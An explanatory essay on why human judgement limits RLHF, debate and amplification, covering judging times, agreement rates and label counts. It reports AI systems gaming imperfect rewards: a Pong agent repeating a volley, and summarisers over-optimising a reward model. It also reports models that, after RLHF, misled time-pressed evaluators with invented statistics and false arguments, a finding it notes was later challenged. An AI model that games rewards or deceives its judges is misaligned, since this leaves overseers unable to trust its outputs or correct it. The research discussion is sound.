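# Human judgement as the bottleneck in training AI systems by oversight

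## Why does training by oversight have to wait for people?

In oversight-based training, an AI system's learning signal comes from someone's evaluation of what it does. Most machine learning gets its signal elsewhere. A language model (a program that predicts how a text continues) starts out by learning from a fixed collection of writing, and a program that learns Go can play against itself and count the score at the end of each game. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call a signal like the Go score "algorithmic" and point out that most useful tasks lack one. For example, no script can tell whether a summary of a court ruling leaves out the part that matters, so a person has to read it.

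A computer can write thousands of summaries while a person reads a handful. If training can only continue once people have judged some of them, the computer may sit idle. The best-known methods of training by oversight are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), debate and amplification, and each needs people at a different point.

### The RLHF loop

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and adjusts to score higher next time, and it needs an enormous number of tries. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered it too expensive to have a person score them all. Instead they asked contractors to compare pairs of one- or two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, trained a second network to predict which clip the contractor would pick, and used its predictions as the score.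 People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how it turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows written instructions.

For a language model the loop goes like this:

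1. The model receives a prompt and writes two or more answers to it.
2. A person reads the answers and picks the best. This is a comparison, and it is the only step in which a person acts.
3. A reward model learns to predict the picks. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score.
4. The language model trains against the reward model. It writes answer after answer, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.
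5. The loop returns to step 1 with the changed model, if there are people available to judge its new answers.

The link between a pick and a score is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers $A$ and $B$ the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, then its prediction that a person will prefer $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and an option with a 2-point lead has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the picks people made as probable as possible.

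In step 4 Ziegler and colleagues train the language model on $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\rho$ the original language model and $\pi$ the one in training. The second term penalises the model for favouring answers that the original would hardly ever have given, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. One reason they give for the penalty is that the reward model is only valid near the outputs it learned from. This limitation is also why the loop has a step 5.

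### Debate and amplification

RLHF assumes that a person who reads two answers can tell which is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method for questions where that assumption fails. Two copies of a system see the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A person then judges which copy gave the most true and useful information. Each copy is trained to win, and one's win is the other's loss. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare the two places in full, only to decide the point where the argument stops. The method depends on the claim that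 "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. The judge acts once per debate, after reading the whole exchange. After training, the system can skip the debate and give only its opening answer, which is what users want.

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, gives them to copies of the current model, and combines the subanswers into an answer. The model then trains to produce that combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round. At first the model's answers are random, so the person is in effect working alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei say that a human has to be in this process because a good answer is defined only by how the person chooses to combine the subanswers. To spare the person this work, they train a second model to imitate the splitting and combining. But the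 second model has to respond to subanswers from a model that keeps changing, so it also needs updating throughout training.

### Why one batch of labels is not enough

A collection of labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers. *Efficient feedback*, an essay on the website Arbital by Paul Christiano, who worked on all three methods, explains why comparisons are not collected once and reused for every model in the same way.

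His example is a system that answers questions. People could write a large table of questions and good answers and reuse it for every later system, but training on it treats any answer unlike the human one as worthless, however good it is. It pushes the system to answer in a human way, even where stiff, formulaic language would be the clearest it could manage, and gives it no practice in saying it doesn't know facts that every human writer knows. Users will also respond to the system's odd mistakes with questions the table doesn't include. It is therefore better to ask the system a question and rate its answer. But those ratings apply only to that system's answers. A different system gives different answers, and so does the same system after more training, so people must keep rating for as long as training lasts. Researchers call judgements of the current version's own outputs on-policy feedback.

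Christiano, Leike and colleagues had run into this problem in 2017. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training (from a simulated judge, in this test), the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without trying to score any, so it repeated the same volley forever. The reward model had captured only part of what matters in Pong, and the system maximised that part. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the problem in language models. The reward model learns from the initial model's outputs, which mostly deserve low scores, so it becomes unreliable on the better outputs that training is meant to reach.

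How much fresh labels matter depends on the task. Ziegler and colleagues compared training on labels for only the original model's outputs with training on labels gathered throughout. For continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, labellers had no real preference between the two resulting models. For summarising news articles and Reddit posts, they preferred the model trained with fresh labels in roughly two thirds of cases. The size of that gap is uncertain because results varied a good deal between training runs and repeating them with people was expensive. The style tasks may have needed so little data that the first labels were enough, which would explain the pattern.

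In the same experiment, a schedule fixed how many labels had to be in before each stretch of training, and training paused if too few had arrived. The schedule was front-loaded, so three quarters of the labels due after the initial batch had to be in by halfway through the run. The software kept at least a thousand requests in the labellers' queue so that they wouldn't run out of work. Ziegler and colleagues disliked this arrangement. A bug in any part stopped everything, and by the time they identified a careless labeller, some of that person's choices had already been used to train the reward model. They decided to work in batches from then on, collecting labels, training, and then collecting labels on the new model's outputs. Each batch could then take much longer to come back, which left time for quality control.

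Other developers used much the same cycle. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, calls its version "iterated online RLHF". *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Anthropic and Meta, for its Llama 2 language model, typically repeated the cycle weekly, giving paid crowdworkers new models to judge. In Anthropic's comparison, the model trained with repeated labelling did better, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the improvement can't all be credited to the labelling.

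### Christiano's three remedies

Christiano's essay proposes three ways to train with less human feedback. The first is to train an evaluator that predicts people's ratings and let it do most of the rating, as a reward model does. He saw an advantage in having it compare answers rather than score them, because "better than that one" keeps its meaning as the system improves, while a mark out of ten would need constant adjustment. RLHF has used such an evaluator from the start, but the Pong result shows that the evaluator also becomes outdated.

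The second is active learning, which means asking people only about the cases where their answer would teach the most. The 2017 experiments used a crude form of it, sending people the clips on which several reward models disagreed, and on some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports far better results. For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen answers. A reward model with a hundred small variants predicts the human choice for every possible pair, and people judge the pair on which the variants differ most. If the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the reward model nothing, while a choice between "Positive" and "Neutral" might be useful. Both the reward model and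 the language model update after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 choices gathered up front.

The choices in that experiment came from a simulator, a larger reward model trained on real human feedback, and real people may be less consistent. The thousandfold gain that Asghari and colleagues project for a million choices is extrapolated from fitted curves. Still, a tenfold saving in feedback is large. Part of it comes from keeping the feedback on-policy, since their method comfortably beat the up-front version even without its clever choice of pairs.

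Christiano's last suggestion is semi-supervised learning, which combines scarce feedback with plentiful data that no one has to judge. Much of this now happens, though not under that name, because a reward model built on a language model has already learned from a vast amount of ordinary text before it is trained on any comparisons.

### Training competitiveness

Slow feedback matters more because AI developers are in a hurry. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use each proposal without losing that lead. He calls this training competitiveness and distinguishes it from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do what people want from advanced AI. A method can be competitive in performance but not in training, and debate may be an example. In an idealised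 setting, strong enough debaters can lead a judge of limited ability to the right answer on an extremely wide class of problems.

Hubinger worries that debate may not be a competitive way to train AI systems because people have to judge it. Debate uses reinforcement learning by self-play in a zero-sum game. This approach has produced very strong players of Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, so debate ought to be competitive too. But the rules of Go determine the winner instantly and automatically, whereas a person has to decide who won a debate. This greatly reduces the number of games the system can learn from, so it has to learn far more from each one. Hubinger doesn't estimate how much more.

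The obvious fix is to train a model to predict the human judge's decisions. Hubinger says this could resolve the problem but might bring safety and competitiveness concerns of its own, which he doesn't specify. The Pong volleys suggest one: debaters that train hard against a predicted judge could learn arguments that persuade the predictor but would not persuade a person. Irving and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, the predictor can be less capable than the debaters and needs less data, and researchers can check it by comparing its judgement with a person's on the same debate. I expect most of the disagreement depends on whether judging stays easy as the debaters improve. The check also still requires a person to judge the latest debaters' arguments.

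### Cost, hours and calendar time

"Human feedback is expensive" can mean that it costs a lot of money, takes many hours of someone's work, or makes a project wait a long time. A project can have one of these problems without the others.

The hours of work are the number of judgements needed times the minutes each one takes. The cost depends on those hours and on what a qualified judge charges, plus spending on instructions, quality checks and unusable labels. Calendar time also depends on the hours, but more qualified judges can shorten it by working in parallel. It also includes the setup before the first label (finding people, agreeing terms and teaching them the task) and the turnaround, the time between sending outputs off and getting usable labels back. Extra judges do little to shorten either. With on-policy feedback, the turnaround recurs because the next batch of outputs does not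 exist until the model has learned from the last one.

In the 2017 Atari experiments, labour cost about as much as computing, so money was hardly an issue, but the timing of the labels caused trouble. Contractors worked at an uneven pace, so labels could bunch up in one narrow part of a game. One simulated robot made erratic progress because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

Asghari and colleagues' method reduces the hours of human work but lengthens the calendar time. It needs a tenth of the judgements, but in batches of 64 that is about three hundred updates, each of which can start only after the choices before it are made. A simulator makes those choices at once. With people, a developer would have to find judges who respond very quickly, or let requests overlap, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and accept slightly out-of-date labels.

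Even a team with a generous budget may have to wait. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, describes labelling companies that are short of people and favour large or famous customers. Work in sought-after fields such as mathematics and coding has to be booked weeks ahead, and the companies plan their workforce much as AI laboratories plan the use of their computers. A team that realises it would be better to have people judge its next model often can't move the date, so it may end up paying them to compare the outputs of a model it has already lost confidence in.

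## How long does one sound human judgement take?

Measured times for one human judgement differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Annotators, who label data for a living, have chosen between two short chatbot replies in under a minute, while experts have needed nearly two hours to compare pieces of professional work. A quick judgement saves time only if it is sound, meaning that a careful judge with no time limit would reach the same verdict. Researchers often can't check this, because there is no agreed right answer to which of two chatbot replies is better. Where they could check, hurried judges were wrong surprisingly often.

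### One minute or seven

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 32 professional annotators on a typical RLHF comparison. Annotators read a conversation of three to five turns and two possible replies, then picked the more helpful reply or called it a tie. In a second set of conversations, they picked the more harmless reply. Each set had 21 annotators, who judged 100 items apiece. The researchers used click logs to time each judgement from opening the item to the final choice, leaving out pauses of more than 30 seconds. The average was 57 seconds for helpfulness and 56 for harmlessness. The medians were about ten seconds lower, so a few slow judgements pulled the averages up.

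The annotators then watched a replay of their own clicks and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, weighed the replies and made their choice. This took about five more minutes, bringing the total to about six minutes per item. The extra time couldn't have improved the choice, because the annotators had already made it. The researchers collected the explanations because they help a language model imitate a particular annotator, and they acknowledge that people may partly rationalise a choice when they explain it afterwards.

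In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, just to choose the better of two longer answers. This was more than seven times as long as the chatbot comparison. One language model wrote difficult questions about restaurant and shop reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and a smaller model answered each question twice. Annotators saw the question, the source document and both answers. The average leaves out extreme values, which probably included breaks.

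Much of the gap is probably reading time. A common estimate for silent reading in English is about 240 words a minute, or about 230 words in 57 seconds and 1,700 in 419 seconds. An annotator who skims the conversation can read short chat replies in 57 seconds, but reading a source document and two long answers can easily take more than 419.

The questions were also harder. They required reasoning, combining information from different parts of a document, or a personal view, so an annotator had to work out what a good answer would contain before comparing the two. CH-Wang and colleagues add that one answer is rarely better than the other in every respect. If one is more accurate and the other more complete, the annotator has to decide which quality matters more. The chatbot annotators could avoid some of these decisions by calling a tie, which they did for 31% of the helpfulness items and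 44% of the harmlessness items.

It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from care, because neither team had correct answers to check whether the faster annotators made more mistakes. The two teams also cleaned their timings differently, so the sevenfold gap is only approximate.

### Getting more from each reading

If most of the time goes into reading, asking for more feedback afterwards should take little longer. In a study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators chose the better answer, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list. This took 455 seconds, only 36 more than the choice alone. An annotator who has compared two long answers has already noticed what is wrong with them, so marking the faults adds little work. The spoken explanations in He and colleagues' study added much more time because annotators had to go through each item again.

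A plain choice between two answers produces one preference pair, a training example recording that one text is better than another. Highlights produce more pairs because a language model rewrites each answer to fix the disliked passages one at a time, and each version forms a pair with the version before it. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so two answers gave $1 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 10.4$ pairs. That is one pair for every 44 seconds of human work, compared with one for every 419 seconds from plain choices.

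But the tenfold increase in pairs does not bring ten times as much information. No person checks that each rewrite is better than the version it replaces, and CH-Wang and colleagues caution against simply counting pairs. They trained the same small model on several kinds of pair, had people compare the results, and rated the models with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. The model trained on 277 plain choices scored 1465 and the one trained on all 1,303 step-by-step rewrites scored 1634, which means that people would prefer the second about 73% of the time.

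Most of that gain didn't come from the number of pairs. The model reached 1620 with only 277 of the step-by-step pairs, and 1612 with 277 pairs that each matched an original answer with its fully corrected version. The differences between these three ratings are well within the margin of error. It seems to have helped that each pair showed the model a specific fault and a correction. Seven minutes of reading produced more useful training data when the annotator also said what was wrong, but not as much as ten separate judgements would have.

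### Work that takes hours

The outputs in these two studies were at most a few paragraphs long. Developers increasingly want AI systems to produce legal memos, spreadsheets and engineering drawings, which take much longer to judge.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured this at OpenAI in *GDPval*. They recruited professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to write tasks based on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then graded the results. Each grader read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of finished work without being told which were by a person and which by an AI system.

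A comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes, and later ones were presumably quicker because the expert already knew the files. Professionals estimated that the tasks took 404 minutes on average to complete, so a first comparison took more than a quarter as long as doing the task.

According to Patwardhan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals, which works out at four or five minutes per task. An expert would then need more than twenty times as long to check the result as GPT-5 took to produce it. The researchers calculated that if a professional had GPT-5 try the task, checked its work and redid the task whenever the work fell short, the professional would save only about a tenth of their time. Training on expert judgements of such work would also be slowed by the time experts take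 to check it.

AI systems already do this work well enough for the problem to matter. In the 2025 comparison, graders rated the work of the strongest system, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of the tasks. Newer systems are more capable and can work on longer tasks. If checking always took about a quarter as long as doing the work, a judge would need more than a full working day to assess a task that takes a person a week. But the ratio may not hold. Automatic tests can make software quicker to check, and a subtle error in a long legal analysis might take longer to find than the analysis took to write.

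### What haste costs

A developer can save time by giving each judge a few minutes and accepting whatever verdict they reach. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable such verdicts are, using two tasks with known right answers.

In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. In the programming task, an evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. The official verdict came from an average of 34 tests per program. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten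 students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python.

Three minutes was too short to read the passages. They averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators could only search for relevant lines or trust the argument.

Wen and colleagues compared the models before and after RLHF. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate the evaluators, who in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests per program.

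| Task | Time limit | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 3 minutes | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 3 minutes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the specialised reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They reported being convinced by invented statistics and by consistent but false arguments. Some faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't putting in less effort.

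The claim that RLHF caused this is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment, ran it again and found no evidence for the original claim. In a version of the article on the forum LessWrong, they say they are not questioning the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

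The error rates from before RLHF were already high, and they don't depend on the disputed training. Evaluators got about two in five reading questions wrong, when guessing would have got about one in two wrong. Wen and colleagues didn't give any group more time, so we can't tell from their experiment how many of these mistakes were caused by haste. Lack of time is probably a large part of the explanation, because the people who set the official answers could read the whole passage. They also worked in groups, which helps for reasons other than time.

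### Why one judge is often not enough

Even experts with plenty of time disagree. Two GDPval graders who judged the same piece of work agreed about 71% of the time, with a tie against a win counted as half an agreement. When experts looked again at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, they judged GPT-5's version better in 23% of their ratings.

CH-Wang and colleagues measured agreement on their long answers with Fleiss's kappa, which discounts agreement that would occur by chance:

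$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreeing pairs of judges and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. The kappa was 0.47, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. If annotators picked the first and second answers equally often, $P_e$ would be 0.5 and a kappa of 0.47 would mean about 73% agreement, close to the GDPval figure. On the short chatbot replies, annotators disagreed with the consensus of the three people who judged the same item in a little over a fifth of cases.

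Suppose that one answer really is better, and that each judge finds it with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 71% implies that $p$ is about 0.82, and a single judge is wrong nearly one time in five. If three judges vote, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92.$$

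With five judges it is right about 96% of the time. Two extra judges therefore cut errors by more than half, and two more roughly halve them again.

This accuracy takes a lot of expert time when the judgements are long. Three experts who each spend 109 minutes on a GDPval task use about five and a half hours in total, not much less than a professional takes to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts at each of 220 tasks from every AI system and had three graders judge each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per system, which take about a year of full-time work at an hour or more each.

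Instead of collecting several judgements on each item, a developer training a reward model can give each judge different items and let the model average out their mistakes. This doesn't reduce the total amount of judging much, because the reward model needs more labels when they are noisy. Repeated judgements matter most where the verdict on a single item has to be right, as with the items developers use to check other annotators.

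Experts may also agree less as AI systems improve. GDPval graders agreed most about the weakest systems, whose work was easy to tell apart from a professional's. When two pieces of work are nearly equal in quality, experts have fewer differences on which to base a judgement.

Adding judges only helps if most of them tend to be right. If each judge is wrong 58.5% of the time, as in the worst of Wen and colleagues' results, the majority of three will be wrong about 63% of the time. To catch an answer that fools most people, judges need more time, more expertise or better information.

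Some disagreement isn't error. Among the ten people who judged both the helpfulness and the harmlessness of chatbot replies, those who often called ties on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). He and colleagues argue that such differences reflect how people judge and that researchers shouldn't treat them as noise. If so, a panel of three gives a rough picture of how opinion divides rather than an answer closer to the right one, and a developer still has to decide whose opinion the system should follow.

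### Can AI help people judge?

If people lack the time or knowledge to find mistakes, an AI system might find mistakes for them. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who read the criticisms noticed flaws they would otherwise have missed. Nat McAleese and colleagues did something similar for computer code in 2024. Their model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Wen and colleagues point out that Saunders's team, unlike most researchers studying AI assistance, tested its method on subtle, misleading errors.

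A list of possible flaws is only useful if the judge can tell which ones are real. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that people could do this with a model's help, because people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, looked at the data again and suspected a simpler explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and copying the model's when they didn't. That works while people know things the model doesn't, so it will work less well as models learn more.

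Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably could not answer themselves. The questions covered medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. The AI system answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew only that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, spending about seven minutes on each. They gave an initial answer, questioned the AI system and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by copying the system. Half of them also read arguments the system had written for both possible answers. These arguments made no significant difference to accuracy overall. They helped on the questions the system got wrong, but the researchers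 had not planned that analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence.

The second experiment gave judges far better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial version of the task. Each judged 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read the AI system's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same system. Judges with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

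The list of suggested questions seems to have distracted some people. Among the first 67, those who had it did slightly worse. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to be useful. The researchers offered the remaining 39 people $15 for each correct answer and let them research for longer, though few took the extra time. In this group, the gap between those with and without the list disappeared.

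The freelancers also became more confident in the AI system's answer after doing their own research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and a judge who confirms some of them may trust the conclusion more.

An accuracy of 74% is less useful for training than it sounds. The system was right 75% of the time, so a judge who always accepted its answer would have scored 75%. That judge would have taught the system nothing, because feedback can only correct a system when the judge notices a mistake. The most useful judges are those who catch the system's errors, and the help in the second experiment didn't make people any better at this.

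These results come from weak forms of help and from AI systems that are now several generations old. A newer system would probably write better lists of things to check, but its mistakes would be harder to spot. Both experiments measured accuracy, not speed. The second experiment gave everyone a target of 20 minutes per question, so it can't show whether help would let a judge reach the same verdict sooner.

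Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the same 48 questions using web searches but no AI system. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but the range was much wider. Two of them answered 43 and 42 questions correctly, more than any of the 106 people who had seen the system's answers, while two others did little better than chance. Ten people are too few to be conclusive, but in this experiment accuracy depended much more on who the judge was than on what help the judge received.

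## How many human judgements does a training run need?

The smallest published RLHF runs used 700 human judgements, which took less than an hour of one person's time. Later runs used tens of thousands, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. Reinforcement learning uses far more scores than even that, but the reward model supplies almost all of them.

### Turning comparisons into scores

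The Bradley–Terry formula is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B).$$

Suppose 40 people compare summary $A$ with summary $B$, and 30 choose $A$. The odds are 3 to 1, so $A$'s score should be $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than $B$'s. If 30 of another 40 people choose $B$ over a third summary, $C$, then $B$ should score 1.1 higher than $C$. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set $C$ at 0, which makes $B$ 1.1 and $A$ 2.2. The formula then predicts that 90% of people would prefer $A$ to $C$, even though nobody has compared the two. Ten summaries make 45 pairs, but comparing nine pairs linked in a chain is enough to give every summary a score.

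During training, the language model keeps writing new summaries that nobody has compared. The reward model can score these too, because it has learned which features good summaries share.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 human comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning for a million episodes, each with one summary and one score. That is about 15 scores per comparison, and a second run of a million episodes would have needed no more labelling. Christiano and colleagues estimated that their method reduced the human labelling needed in their 2017 experiments by roughly a factor of a thousand. In the racing game Enduro, their system learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, about 3,000 frames per comparison.

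However, all million scores rest on the same 64,832 human choices. The formula also assumes that a single number can represent what people prefer. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture in his course on RLHF, objects that preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on how someone frames the question, and can even go in a circle, with $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, which no set of scores can fit. Christiano and colleagues allowed for simple mistakes by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted chance of any choice at 95%, however far apart the scores are, and so limits how much one careless click can distort them.

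### What published runs have used

Published counts are hard to compare because researchers count different things. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt instead of choosing between two. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The roughly 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training data therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

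Someone who ranks four answers reads four answers and produces six comparisons, while someone who judges six separate pairs reads twelve. But the comparisons within a ranking overlap heavily. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the comparisons were shuffled together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Keeping each ranking together in training solved this. So 33,000 rankings give more information than 33,000 separate comparisons, though surely much less than a million. The labellers also wrote example answers for an earlier stage of training, which had about 13,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

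The size of a dataset can also understate how many judgements went into it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA with 7,118 pairs of answers. The labelling company had three to five people judge each pair, and Wang and colleagues then discarded about a third of the pairs because people disagreed too much or had no overall preference. They must therefore have started with around 10,000 pairs and between 30,000 and 50,000 individual judgements.

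The table below converts the counts into hours. Where there is no reported time, the estimate multiplies the number of judgements by 57 seconds and by 419 seconds, the average times for short and long answers in the previous section.

| Run | What each person judged | Judgements | Hours of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, simulated robots | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | 700 per task | Under 1 |
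| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, Atari games | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | 5,500 per game | About 5 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two short summaries | 64,832 | Thousands |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | A ranking of 4–9 answers | About 33,000 | 500–3,800 (estimate) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Two answers | 30,000–50,000 | 500–5,800 (estimate) |
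| Asghari and colleagues, 2026 | Two answers, with a simulated judge | Under 20,000 | 300–2,300 if people had judged |

The InstructGPT estimate is probably too low, because ranking nine answers takes longer than choosing between two. The HelpSteer2 annotators also rated each answer on several scales and wrote a reason for their choice. For the summaries, even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, although each summary was shorter than 48 tokens (about 36 words). Labellers had to write their interpretation of each summary before they saw the original post, and then rate their confidence in their choice on a nine-point scale.

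Most of these numbers are old, and the companies behind today's leading chatbots rarely publish theirs. Lambert calls collecting this data the most opaque part of the later stages of training a modern model. Very few open models come with both their human comparisons and a description of how people made them, and he considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples.

### Do more labels make a better reward model?

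Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and measured how often each predicted a person's choice. Doubling the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports a roughly constant gain per doubling, with some irregularities.

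A constant gain per doubling means that each improvement takes twice as much work as the one before. Going from 32,000 comparisons to 64,000 helped about as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000, but took four times as much labelling. If the 1.1 is in percentage points, another ten points would take about nine doublings, or more than 30 million comparisons. The trend would stop long before that, because labellers who judged the same pair of summaries made the same choice 72% of the time, and a reward model can't predict choices that vary from person to person. Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

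Results on other datasets are less regular. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares four datasets of between 30,000 and 200,000 examples. For most of them, adding data didn't improve accuracy on most tasks, and it sometimes lowered scores on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. However, another group found that its reward model was still improving at 2.9 million examples. The results probably vary because the datasets differ in content, so no single number of labels is enough for every project.

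Quality seems to account for a lot of this. One RewardBench category tests whether a reward model can tell a good chat answer from a great one. Wang and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on Anthropic's public comparisons got no more than 60% right in this category, where guessing would get 50%. The same kind of model trained on the original HelpSteer2 ratings got more than 80%.

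The 7,118 new pairs, combined with those ratings, produced a reward model that scored 94.1 overall on RewardBench, the best of more than 140 models in October 2024. Wang and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. It scored 84.0 without any of their data, so their labels added about ten points. This agrees with the result that a larger model helped more than a larger dataset did. It also means that any count of labels is incomplete unless we know what the starting model could do.

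It is less clear whether developers should throw away doubtful labels. When Wang and colleagues removed the pairs that divided their annotators, agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily. But removing disagreements is bound to raise agreement, so this doesn't show that the reward model learned more. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but still worth keeping.

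When Stiennon and colleagues had three people judge the same pair, the majority choice agreed with the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeller. This gain is about half the one calculated in the previous section for a panel of three. The researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so the labellers had no firm standard to match. The researchers usually collected one label per pair and used the rest of the labellers' time for new pairs.

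### When training goes further than the labels

The Pong volleys came from training too hard against an incomplete reward model. To see when this happens with text, Stiennon and colleagues trained several versions of their summariser against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the original model. People then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model's scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton looked for general laws behind it.

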